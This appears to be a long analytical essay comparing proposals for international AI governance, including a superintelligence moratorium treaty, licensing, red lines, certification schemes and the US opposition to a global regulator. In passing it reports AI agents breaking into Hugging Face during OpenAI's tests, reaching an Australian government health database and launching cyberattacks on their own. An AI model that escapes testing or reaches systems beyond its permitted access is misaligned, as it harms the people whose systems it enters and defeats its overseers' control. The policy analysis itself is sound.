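An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the registers, keep the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the thresholds. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

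Each state would punish its own researchers and companies for violations. If the Council found that a state had broken the treaty, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

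The enforcement rules have a serious gap. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This would make the treaty easiest to enforce against countries that are unlikely to build superintelligence first. Inspectors would still be present at declared sites, and China and the United States would have their own intelligence services. But if one suspected the other of hiding a project and could not get in, it would have few options besides applying pressure itself or attacking a nuclear power.

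### Licences, red lines and conditional treaties

Most people who want binding limits ask for less than this. Bengio told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. They would also have to report security incidents and carry liability insurance. He wants international agreements to guarantee all this, though he didn't say whether an international agency or each national government should issue the licences. He is also more hopeful than MIRI, and said he was confident that researchers could create AI that demonstrably stays under human control.

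The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for prohibitions on "red lines", which its organisers define as uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include mass surveillance, giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Call, led the campaign and launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety.

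The campaign leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. That makes the call easy to sign, but the signatories may have quite different prohibitions in mind. It asked governments to have an agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but none of that year's summit texts comes close to establishing one.

A month after the launch, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to carry out this prohibition.

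A conditional treaty would leave most AI development alone and impose duties only above an agreed threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes setting that threshold by the amount of compute used in training. Above it, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments would first have to give the network that power.

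Other versions would use a measured ability as the trigger instead of an amount of compute. At the General Assembly in September 2026, about twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, proposed that UN members explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement, quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026), also mentions setting standards and enabling verification, but it does not commit any country to stop anything once the states have met.

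A capability trigger has a political advantage, because a government that doubts the danger should expect models never to cross the threshold, and so should expect the treaty to restrict it little. But developers have to build a model before anyone can measure what it does. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once a dangerous model exists, controls are needed on how people run it as well as on new training.

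Testers may also disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge may still be harmless, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A chatbot that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the work with AI.

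Suppose a company plans the largest training run so far. MIRI's moratorium would prohibit the run. A licensing system would allow it to start once independent experts were satisfied. The conditional treaty would have auditors examine the project and give them the power to pause it. Most of the red lines the campaign gives as examples would allow the company to finish the model and sell it, as long as nobody used it for a prohibited purpose.

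| Instrument | What it stops | When | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (Scher and colleagues) | All training above a ceiling, and research that would get round it | Before training, until governments lift the ban | Those who want to resume must persuade the Council that it is safe |
| Licence (Bengio) | Frontier models without approval | Before training and before deployment | The developer must show that the system is safe |
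| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Projects that auditors find too risky | Once a project passes the compute threshold | The overseers must judge the risk unacceptable |
| Red line (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | Listed uses and behaviours | At all times, though often after training | The enforcer must show that someone crossed the line |

The last column matters most because the science of testing is immature. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If that is still so, a regulator who applied Bengio's standard strictly would refuse every licence for a frontier model, which would be close to a moratorium. A regulator who accepted whatever evidence developers could offer would approve most of them. Under licensing, the main decision therefore belongs to whoever sets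 the standard of proof. Under a red line, the same uncertainty favours the developer, because the enforcer must supply the proof.

### Thresholds that go out of date

FLOP limits measure danger only indirectly, and the relation changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about one eighty-first as much. The unregistered cluster of 16 chips, which would have needed two years to train it, could do it in nine days.

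Other proposals face the same problem. In those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Trager's group at 10²⁴ and PauseAI at 10²⁵. The strictest and loosest thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, which suggests that nobody has a good way to choose one. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the threshold at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months.

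Revising the threshold often helps only while inspectors can find clusters of the relevant size. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. If the threshold kept falling, the authority would eventually have to look inside ordinary people's computers. They doubt this would be practical and consider it morally undesirable.

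The ban on research is meant to slow the fall. Given the treaty's aim, the reasoning is sound, and a ban would probably have a large effect, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay within the law. But the treaty would then depend on limiting research advances, which are much harder to count than chips. A single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's chatbots, may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress. The proposal acknowledges that a few people with common hardware could work on an alternative approach to AI unnoticed. The ban could keep the thresholds useful for longer, perhaps for many years, but nobody can say how long.

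Models that already exist are a further problem. The draft concentrates on training because it judged, in August 2025, that running existing models would not bring superintelligence much closer. It warned that the job would get harder if governments waited. A year later, Bengio described to the Security Council how agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. A limit on new training adopted now would leave such models in existence, so the treaty would need stronger controls on their use than the draft proposes.

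### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring most other countries in. Members could buy AI chips and use large clusters under supervision, while the treaty would presume against any sale to outsiders. This is a strong incentive, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and a Dutch one, ASML, makes all the machines for printing them. (Taiwan could not easily sign as a state, so the authors suggest that it declare itself bound, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.)

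The terms are less attractive to a middle-sized power. Other states could propose amendments, but unless the Council had been expanded, the American and Chinese governments alone would decide whether to adopt them. A country such as India or France would be accepting rules that those two governments could rewrite without its consent. The proposal leaves the Council's membership open to negotiation, and the two governments would probably have to concede some seats.

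They have no comparable way to bring in the two founders. They admit that the political will does not exist, and that the treaty would require America to give up its technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day at the Security Council, China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, but a government can support those without accepting a ban on its best models.

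The paper also describes a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and information exchange and reaches binding limits only in its later stages. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on that month resembles one of the early steps, and it has some value even if nothing follows. But the early steps demand little of either government, so their success would be almost no evidence that either would accept the later ones. The paper has a good reply to the problem of small states refusing, but its response to a refusal by the United States or China is mostly a plan for being ready if opinion shifts.

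### Limits that might never end

The draft treaty has unlimited duration, but the halt is intended to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The proposal suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving control problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

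These conditions appear in the explanation but not in the treaty's articles. The articles provide for a review conference every three years, but any relaxation of the limits would need the Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely, whether out of caution or because the freeze suited it. The authors consider the difficulty of weakening the treaty a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure.

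Evidence that control methods work would also be hard to gather. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of control to appear only in very advanced systems, which the treaty would keep anyone from building. Researchers would have to show that their methods work on weaker models, and a cautious government could always say that the results might not carry over. The treaty does let the Technical Body permit larger runs for safety evaluations, so officials could test the methods in steps, but it doesn't require them to.

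In response to the broader worry about lasting state control, Scher and colleagues concede that registers of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. But they expect that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people in a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. Someone who shares that expectation may reasonably prefer the treaty. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible, because that person would be accepting a certain drawback, the treaty's powers, to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

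The authors could partly answer the objection by writing the conditions for lifting the ban into the articles, or by having the limits expire unless the Council voted to renew them. They would see a danger in an expiry date, though, since one government could then end the halt by withholding its vote.

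## The case against a global regulator and for open innovation

An expiry date would not win over the United States government, which objects to any global authority over AI, temporary or permanent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave its reasons to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. They run roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers should answer to the people who live under their laws. Americans' representatives will regulate AI for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people.
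2. The United States has already acted to keep frontier development safe.
3. New global structures would therefore hold back a useful technology without need.

He said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", MeriTalk reported. He did not object to governments discussing AI, but said that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews.

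In support of the second step, Kratsios said that officials test new capabilities with the leading laboratories, run clearinghouses that coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities, and have clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. These safeguards came from the executive branch, not from the legislature that his first step relies on. In February, his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had described lawmakers as still building a national framework.

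Kratsios's appeal to accountable lawmakers also supports his case less than he wants. The Senate would have to approve a treaty before the United States could ratify it, so Americans' representatives would decide that too. Sam Altman made nearly the same point about accountability that day but drew the opposite conclusion. He said decisions about AI should go through "governments accountable to the people they serve" and that this "will require co-operation" at the international level, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Kratsios's objection is stronger against a body that could rewrite its own rules after a country had joined.

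Trump gave the General Assembly a different reason the day before. He described a race in which "whoever wins, superintelligence wins", and promised not to stifle the technology's growth. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming, and that he had called the existential threat a "hoax" earlier that month. Outlets' versions of the speech differ in places, and Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript on the day. Kratsios's argument depends on national safeguards that work, but someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to want a regulator at any level. Trump did, however, tell the Assembly that his government would monitor the technology and use its existing law enforcement powers when necessary.

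### How the American position hardened

The United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice-President Vance still called for international regulatory regimes, but ones that would encourage the creation of AI instead of stifling it, according to Felvidék.ma's *Az Egyesült Államok nem írta alá a nyilatkozatot* (2025).

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes its complaints about burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The last complaint is about who writes the rules, so it would be a weak argument against a body that excluded China. The plan also supported cooperation among like-minded countries.

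CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States opposed the UN's plans at a Security Council debate that September, a day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called this a misreading. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him as saying, "The regulation stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions." Gill was right about the Global Dialogue, which only convenes governments, but Kratsios worries about what such a forum might become. The IAEA's history gives him some support, because its powers grew for forty years, although states had to agree to the increases.

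The bluntest version of this case came on 20 February 2026, when Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and that AI governance "must be local" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the Global Dialogue, and warned that the world could leave AI unused, as he thinks it did nuclear power for decades. He offered American technology instead of common rules. American agencies would help developing countries pay for it, a new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help them use it, and another programme would integrate foreign companies' products into American systems.

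That offer does not quite leave every country to its own laws. Nextgov reports that the White House wants to shape global norms through technological superiority. American officials have also warned the EU against regulating AI further. If governance must be local, Europeans should be free to regulate AI more strictly than Americans do.

The administration cooperates more than Kratsios's speeches suggest. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not yet decided how to do so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris Call talks in November, where participants agreed that AI's security risks need an international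 governance framework, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The US government did not sign, but later that month Bessent praised an agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI.

These facts are consistent if the administration objects mainly to outsiders enforcing rules on Americans, rather than to all global governance. It can share methods with allies or exchange promises with China and still keep all enforcement at home.

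### Early rules and established companies

Kratsios also argued in New Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy.

Opponents of a global regulator argue that regulators who write rules before they understand a technology will make mistakes, and that international rules are especially hard to correct because many governments have to agree. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, either the United States or China could keep the treaty's limits in place long after the evidence had changed. Opponents also argue that every company that has to comply needs lawyers, auditors and security staff, and that a large company can spread that expense over far more customers than a new one can.

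In a 2024 article in *The Economist* about European rules, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of Spotify accepted regulation of known harms but argued that pre-emptive rules against theoretical harms from open-source AI would stifle innovation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that AI executives who ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest. Roytburg reports that when Dario Amodei called in September for companies to slow down, Huang called the fears overblown. Huang had an interest of his own, because a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, so the arguments need to be judged separately from the motives of the people making them.

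Data protection law provides some evidence that rules can favour incumbents. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They mostly kept the largest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising.

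Rules for frontier AI might not have the same effect. The data protection law applied to almost anyone with a website, whereas most proposals for frontier models apply only above a threshold of computing power, and nearly all the developers above it are incumbents. Such rules would cost OpenAI and Google money but exempt a start-up that adapts someone else's model. They could still make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier. A threshold as low as the 10²¹ FLOP that Miotti and Wasil proposed would also cover many small developers.

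The case for waiting also assumes that governments can repair the harm from regulating too late more easily than the harm from regulating too early. That is plausible for a fault in hiring software, where a court can order compensation for the applicants and the company can change the program, but not for irreversible harm. People who make the economic argument therefore also need to give a reason to think that irreversible harm is unlikely, or that something other than a regulator would prevent it.

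### Building defences instead of limiting access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against a global regulator and for open innovation. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods may improve quickly, but hospitals and banks change their habits slowly, especially where a mistake could kill someone. That gives people time to find faults and decide how much to let AI systems do.

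Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences, export controls and bans on publishing a model's weights. They think these policies will be hard to enforce, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. They also think the policies would be dangerous if they worked, because much of the world might then rely on a handful of models, and a flaw in one would affect every product built on it.

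Opponents of a global regulator would rather put defences closer to where the harm occurs. A developer cannot easily stop a model from helping with fraud, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and web browsers can catch the fraudulent message, whichever model wrote it. Software companies can use AI to find holes in their programs before attackers do. Governments could strengthen the existing protections against biological weapons that apply after someone has the knowledge to make one but before they have built it.

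Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, and they want governments to support it by funding research on risks, protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports. Much of this also appears in the Paris Call. Their argument therefore counts against an authority that decides who may build or have powerful AI, but not against an international body that gathers evidence. They add that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power.

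Scher and colleagues disagree with them that defenders can keep up, because some attacks may always be far cheaper than the defence against them. The answer probably differs between computer security and biology, so neither side can settle the question in general. A company can stop a new attack by repairing its software, but nobody can repair people's immune systems that quickly.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 counts against the view that slow adoption gives people time to adapt. The agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks did not delay them. A developer is the first user of its own models and has strong reasons to use them early. But the incident was a hack, which security teams already know how to handle, so it is poor evidence of how society would cope with an engineered virus.

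Bessent said in November, on behalf of the Trump administration, that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That month the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this nonproliferation. The administration opposes a global authority that would limit who can build powerful AI, but it is trying to impose such a limit on China.

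### Published models

Defenders of open-weight models also often argue that openness lets outsiders scrutinize models and work independently of their developers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told a congressional committee in 2023 that open science and open-source AI prevent "black box" systems and make companies more accountable. Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that open models should be safer because many outsiders can examine them, and that publishing them keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Researchers who have the weights can test a model without the developer's permission and keep testing the same version after the company has moved on to another.

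Independence matters most to countries with no leading developer of their own. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or a foreign government orders a cut-off. Mistral, which publishes many of its models, promotes this independence to European customers. In December 2026, it and seven other large European companies pledged to work together on AI, and it plans to develop computing capacity in Europe with the chip-machine maker ASML. At the same conference, Commission President von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies in the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Kratsios recommends American open models for much the same reason.

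Both benefits are real but limited. Researchers can study how an open model behaves, but they still can't determine its aims from its weights, and most developers keep their training data private. Anyone with the weights can also train the safeguards out of a model, and nobody can recall the copies. How much this adds to the danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones in capability. Users also gain only partial independence, because they rely on the developer to release the next model. Zuckerberg himself wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

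None of this commits a supporter of open models to opposing international coordination. Hugging Face and Mistral both signed the Paris Call. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that his government supported "the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance". A year later its ambassador, Fu Cong, called on countries to promote open-source models, as The Free Press Journal (2026) reported. The two questions have produced several combinations of answers:

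| Holder | Open models | International coordination |
|---|---|---|
| United States government | In favour, preferably American ones | Shared practice and bilateral agreements; no global governance |
| China | In favour | A central role for the UN |
| Hugging Face and Mistral | In favour; they host or publish them | Signed the Paris Call |
| Anthropic | Keeps its models' weights private | Wants common testing standards; signed the Paris Call |

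Releasing open models can conflict with the Paris Call's shutdown promise. Mistral can keep the promise for a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot switch off a copy that somebody has downloaded. Anyone who turns the Call into detailed rules will have to exempt open models from the promise or give their developers a different duty.

### Harm that begins abroad

National law has trouble with dangers that start abroad. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticises Kratsios for never explaining how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad designed with AI's help, or from a cyberattack that spread and adapted by itself. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat none of its members "can contain alone".

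One reply is that a country can protect itself at home. Software with its flaws fixed resists attacks from anywhere, and a country that can make vaccines quickly benefits wherever a virus comes from. This is the resilience argument again, and it doesn't require foreign governments to cooperate. But it works much better for rich countries. Kratsios's export programme might help poorer ones catch up, though he presented it as help with adopting AI and said little about defending against it. These defences also usually limit damage rather than prevent it, and a fast pandemic could kill many people before a vaccine was ready. American prosecutors can't do much about a culprit abroad either, unless the country where that person lives helps.

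Export rules act earlier, because they can keep a foreign developer from getting the chips for a large project. In November, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and Bessent thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. He may be right, but he was defending his government's policy. Export rules can slow a rival's biggest projects, but they don't make those projects safer. They also don't affect models that anyone can already download, or careless developers in countries that can buy the chips freely.

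A government can also put conditions on foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does. That gives it some power over OpenAI or a large Chinese company, but none over a criminal group or a laboratory that sells nothing there.

Bilateral warnings might cover some of what is left. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). By the end of September the two governments had also agreed on a channel for incidents. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system, an early call to Washington could help a great deal, but Chinese officials would have to notice in time and be willing to admit what had happened. The channel would not include any other country.

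These answers are mostly for Americans, and they look weaker from a country like Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government database of health statistics. Australia's own defences did not stop it. American export rules are aimed at China, and the channel between the United States and China does not include Australia. Stricter testing in the United States might have prevented the break-in, but Australia's parliament cannot require it. Under Kratsios's principle that each country's representatives should legislate for their own people, Australians have no say over how OpenAI tests its agents.

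The kind of coordination Helberg described could at least get Australia a prompt warning next time. Australian officials would not learn from it whether an American company had tested its agents properly beforehand, and they could not judge that from the company's own report unless the two countries agreed on what a proper test is.

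## The case for an international body that sets standards and tests models

On 21 September 2026, two days before he disclosed the break-in, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and 21 other leaders endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a request for that kind of agreement. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre had launched it that day. Supporters of this middle position want countries to test models in the same way, report serious incidents to one another and warn each other of dangerous abilities. National governments would still make and enforce the law.

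In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders first ask companies to adopt open safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. This is an odd request, since only a legislature can make testing mandatory for an unwilling developer. The leaders also ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on evaluators they trust. Finally, they ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

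Those last three powers differ in strength. Setting standards would let the institution write the common tests. "Enable verification" could mean training national testers and supplying their methods, or sending its own inspectors. Governments would convene once a model had crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not say what the meeting could decide or whether the company would have to wait for it. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests that he would like inspectors. His fellow signatories have agreed only to explore the idea.

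The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries include Finland, Norway, four of their Nordic and Baltic neighbours, Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Nearly all the frontier developers are based in those four countries, so the Call began as a request to them from countries that mostly use the models.

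### What Altman and Amodei asked for

Two AI developers gave the Security Council a similar list of requests on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let a government assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments. Finally, he asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of AI incidents that matter for global security.

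Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with what people intend, monitor it and keep it safe. This is close to Bengio's licensing proposal, but Bengio would have independent experts judge the evidence. In Xinhua's account, Altman did not say who would judge it.

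Altman used to call for a stronger international body. In 2023 he and two colleagues suggested an authority that could restrict deployment. In New Delhi in February 2026 he again proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). But in June he told the G7 leaders at Evian that he wanted an "international forum for discussion" that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

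In July Sam Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* as led by the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him saying it would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He still named the nuclear agency as a model, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards. The comparison fits in that the agency helps states with a useful technology if they accept its conditions. It fits less well for inspection, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question.

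In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. In these reports, neither Altman nor Amodei says he wants international limits on what a company may build, or an outside body with the right to stop a company. Amodei's proposed ban on biological weapons work would be binding, but it would apply to the people who misuse a model. Nearly every state has already renounced such weapons by treaty, so the ban would place little extra burden on Anthropic.

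The companies may want rules that suit them. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like predictable rules. In its policy agenda, OpenAI also supports a federal law that would override state laws on the same frontier risks. The largest companies would probably also help write a common test.

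But Kenya and Moldova have no frontier developer to protect, and their leaders endorsed much the same list. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had just dealt with an attack by OpenAI's agents, and he asked the Council for more disclosure than Altman did. Even overriding state laws would help small developers, who are least able to afford complying with many sets of rules.

The suspicion is therefore a good reason to keep the companies from controlling common tests, but not to reject the tests. After several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed conditions to prevent such control in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and evaluators should keep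 full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find. Evaluators now work without uniform rules, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with the companies that let them in. An international standard could include the proposed conditions, which would be harder for a single evaluator to demand.

### Reporting incidents

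Bengio and all three company heads told the Security Council that they wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of the middle position to agree on, since a government can report an accident without accepting any limit on its companies.

The proposals still differ in what people would report and who would see it. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Without a common definition, one country might record every safeguard failure and another only cases in which someone was hurt, so nobody could tell whether incidents were becoming more frequent. Amodei's notification system would cover only incidents that matter for global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did.

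A full trace would help other companies find out whether the same attack had reached them, but it could also teach an attacker how to repeat it. Altman's secure channels would reduce that danger, but they would leave the public and most researchers unable to check a company's account. Software firms often face this problem with ordinary security flaws. They tend to warn the people at risk privately and publish the details after a repair. A reporting system for AI could work the same way if somebody set a deadline for publication.

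The Australian case shows why the deadline matters. OpenAI's agent got into the government website in June, according to The Indian Express (2026), and Albanese told reporters about it in late September. A reporting rule would have to specify how quickly a developer must report an incident, and whether it tells the foreign government directly or goes through its own. None of the speakers' proposals, as reported, specifies either.

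The G7 countries currently ask much less of companies. Under the Hiroshima process, developers fill in a voluntary questionnaire. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether the company uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. OpenAI answered "yes", but a foreign official who read that would learn nothing about any particular incident.

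### Certifying states

In 2023 Robert Trager and his co-authors worked out how common standards could have consequences without an international police force. Their scheme, jurisdictional certification, has four steps:

1. States found an international AI organisation, which sets minimum standards for how a government should oversee AI.
2. The organisation audits governments. It checks whether a state has adequate rules and applies them, and leaves the companies and their models to that state's own regulator.
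3. States that pass receive a certificate for their whole jurisdiction.
4. Certified states change their own trade laws. They refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified states, and they stop exporting specialised inputs such as AI chips to them. The organisation could make these trade rules a condition of certification.

Suppose a government lets its laboratories skip the required tests. The auditors find out and withdraw its certificate. Its AI companies then lose customers abroad and have trouble buying chips, so they have a reason to press their government to tighten the rules.

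The import rule would be hard to apply to physical goods, because a customs officer can't see which model helped to design a car part. It would be easier to apply to AI services sold directly. The larger difficulty would come if the United States stayed out, because other countries could not keep American chips from American companies and would have to give up American models to carry out their threat.

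But in June 2026, other governments were the ones depending on access to American models. A Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for a time, and Macron pleaded with Trump at the G7 not to keep the best AI within the United States. Governments that have to plead for these models are badly placed to refuse them. They do have some power, since the European market is large and the Dutch government, which signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call, can restrict exports of the machines that print advanced chips. But restricting access to that market or exports of those machines would hurt their own economies too.

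Altman's forum and Macron's proposal of November 2026 also use access as leverage. Altman would offer the technology to participants, while Macron would threaten to close markets to companies that did not accept the Paris Call's principles.

| Scheme | Who has to comply | With what | What they lose if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and co-authors, 2023) | States | A common standard of regulation, checked by auditors | Export markets and AI chips |
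| US-led forum (Altman, July 2026) | Nations and companies | The forum's rules | Access to the technology |
| Condition on market access (Macron, November 2026) | Companies | The principles of the Paris Call | Access to markets |

Macron's version has the weakest standard. A company could accept the principles to keep its customers and then change very little, because the Paris Call doesn't define what counts as keeping each promise. Officials would need to decide, for example, how much access an outside expert must get for an evaluation to count as independent. They could take such definitions from a standards body if one existed.

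Macron may have had a source for these standards in mind. AWP's *G7-Gipfel* reported that he said in June that some democracies would begin within months to build a platform for common standards, including on cybersecurity. If the platform wrote the standards and a market condition enforced them, the result would be fairly close to Trager's scheme. One important difference is that a club of democracies would exclude China however well it regulated, while Trager's certification would be open to any state that passed the audit.

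### What the network of institutes has tested

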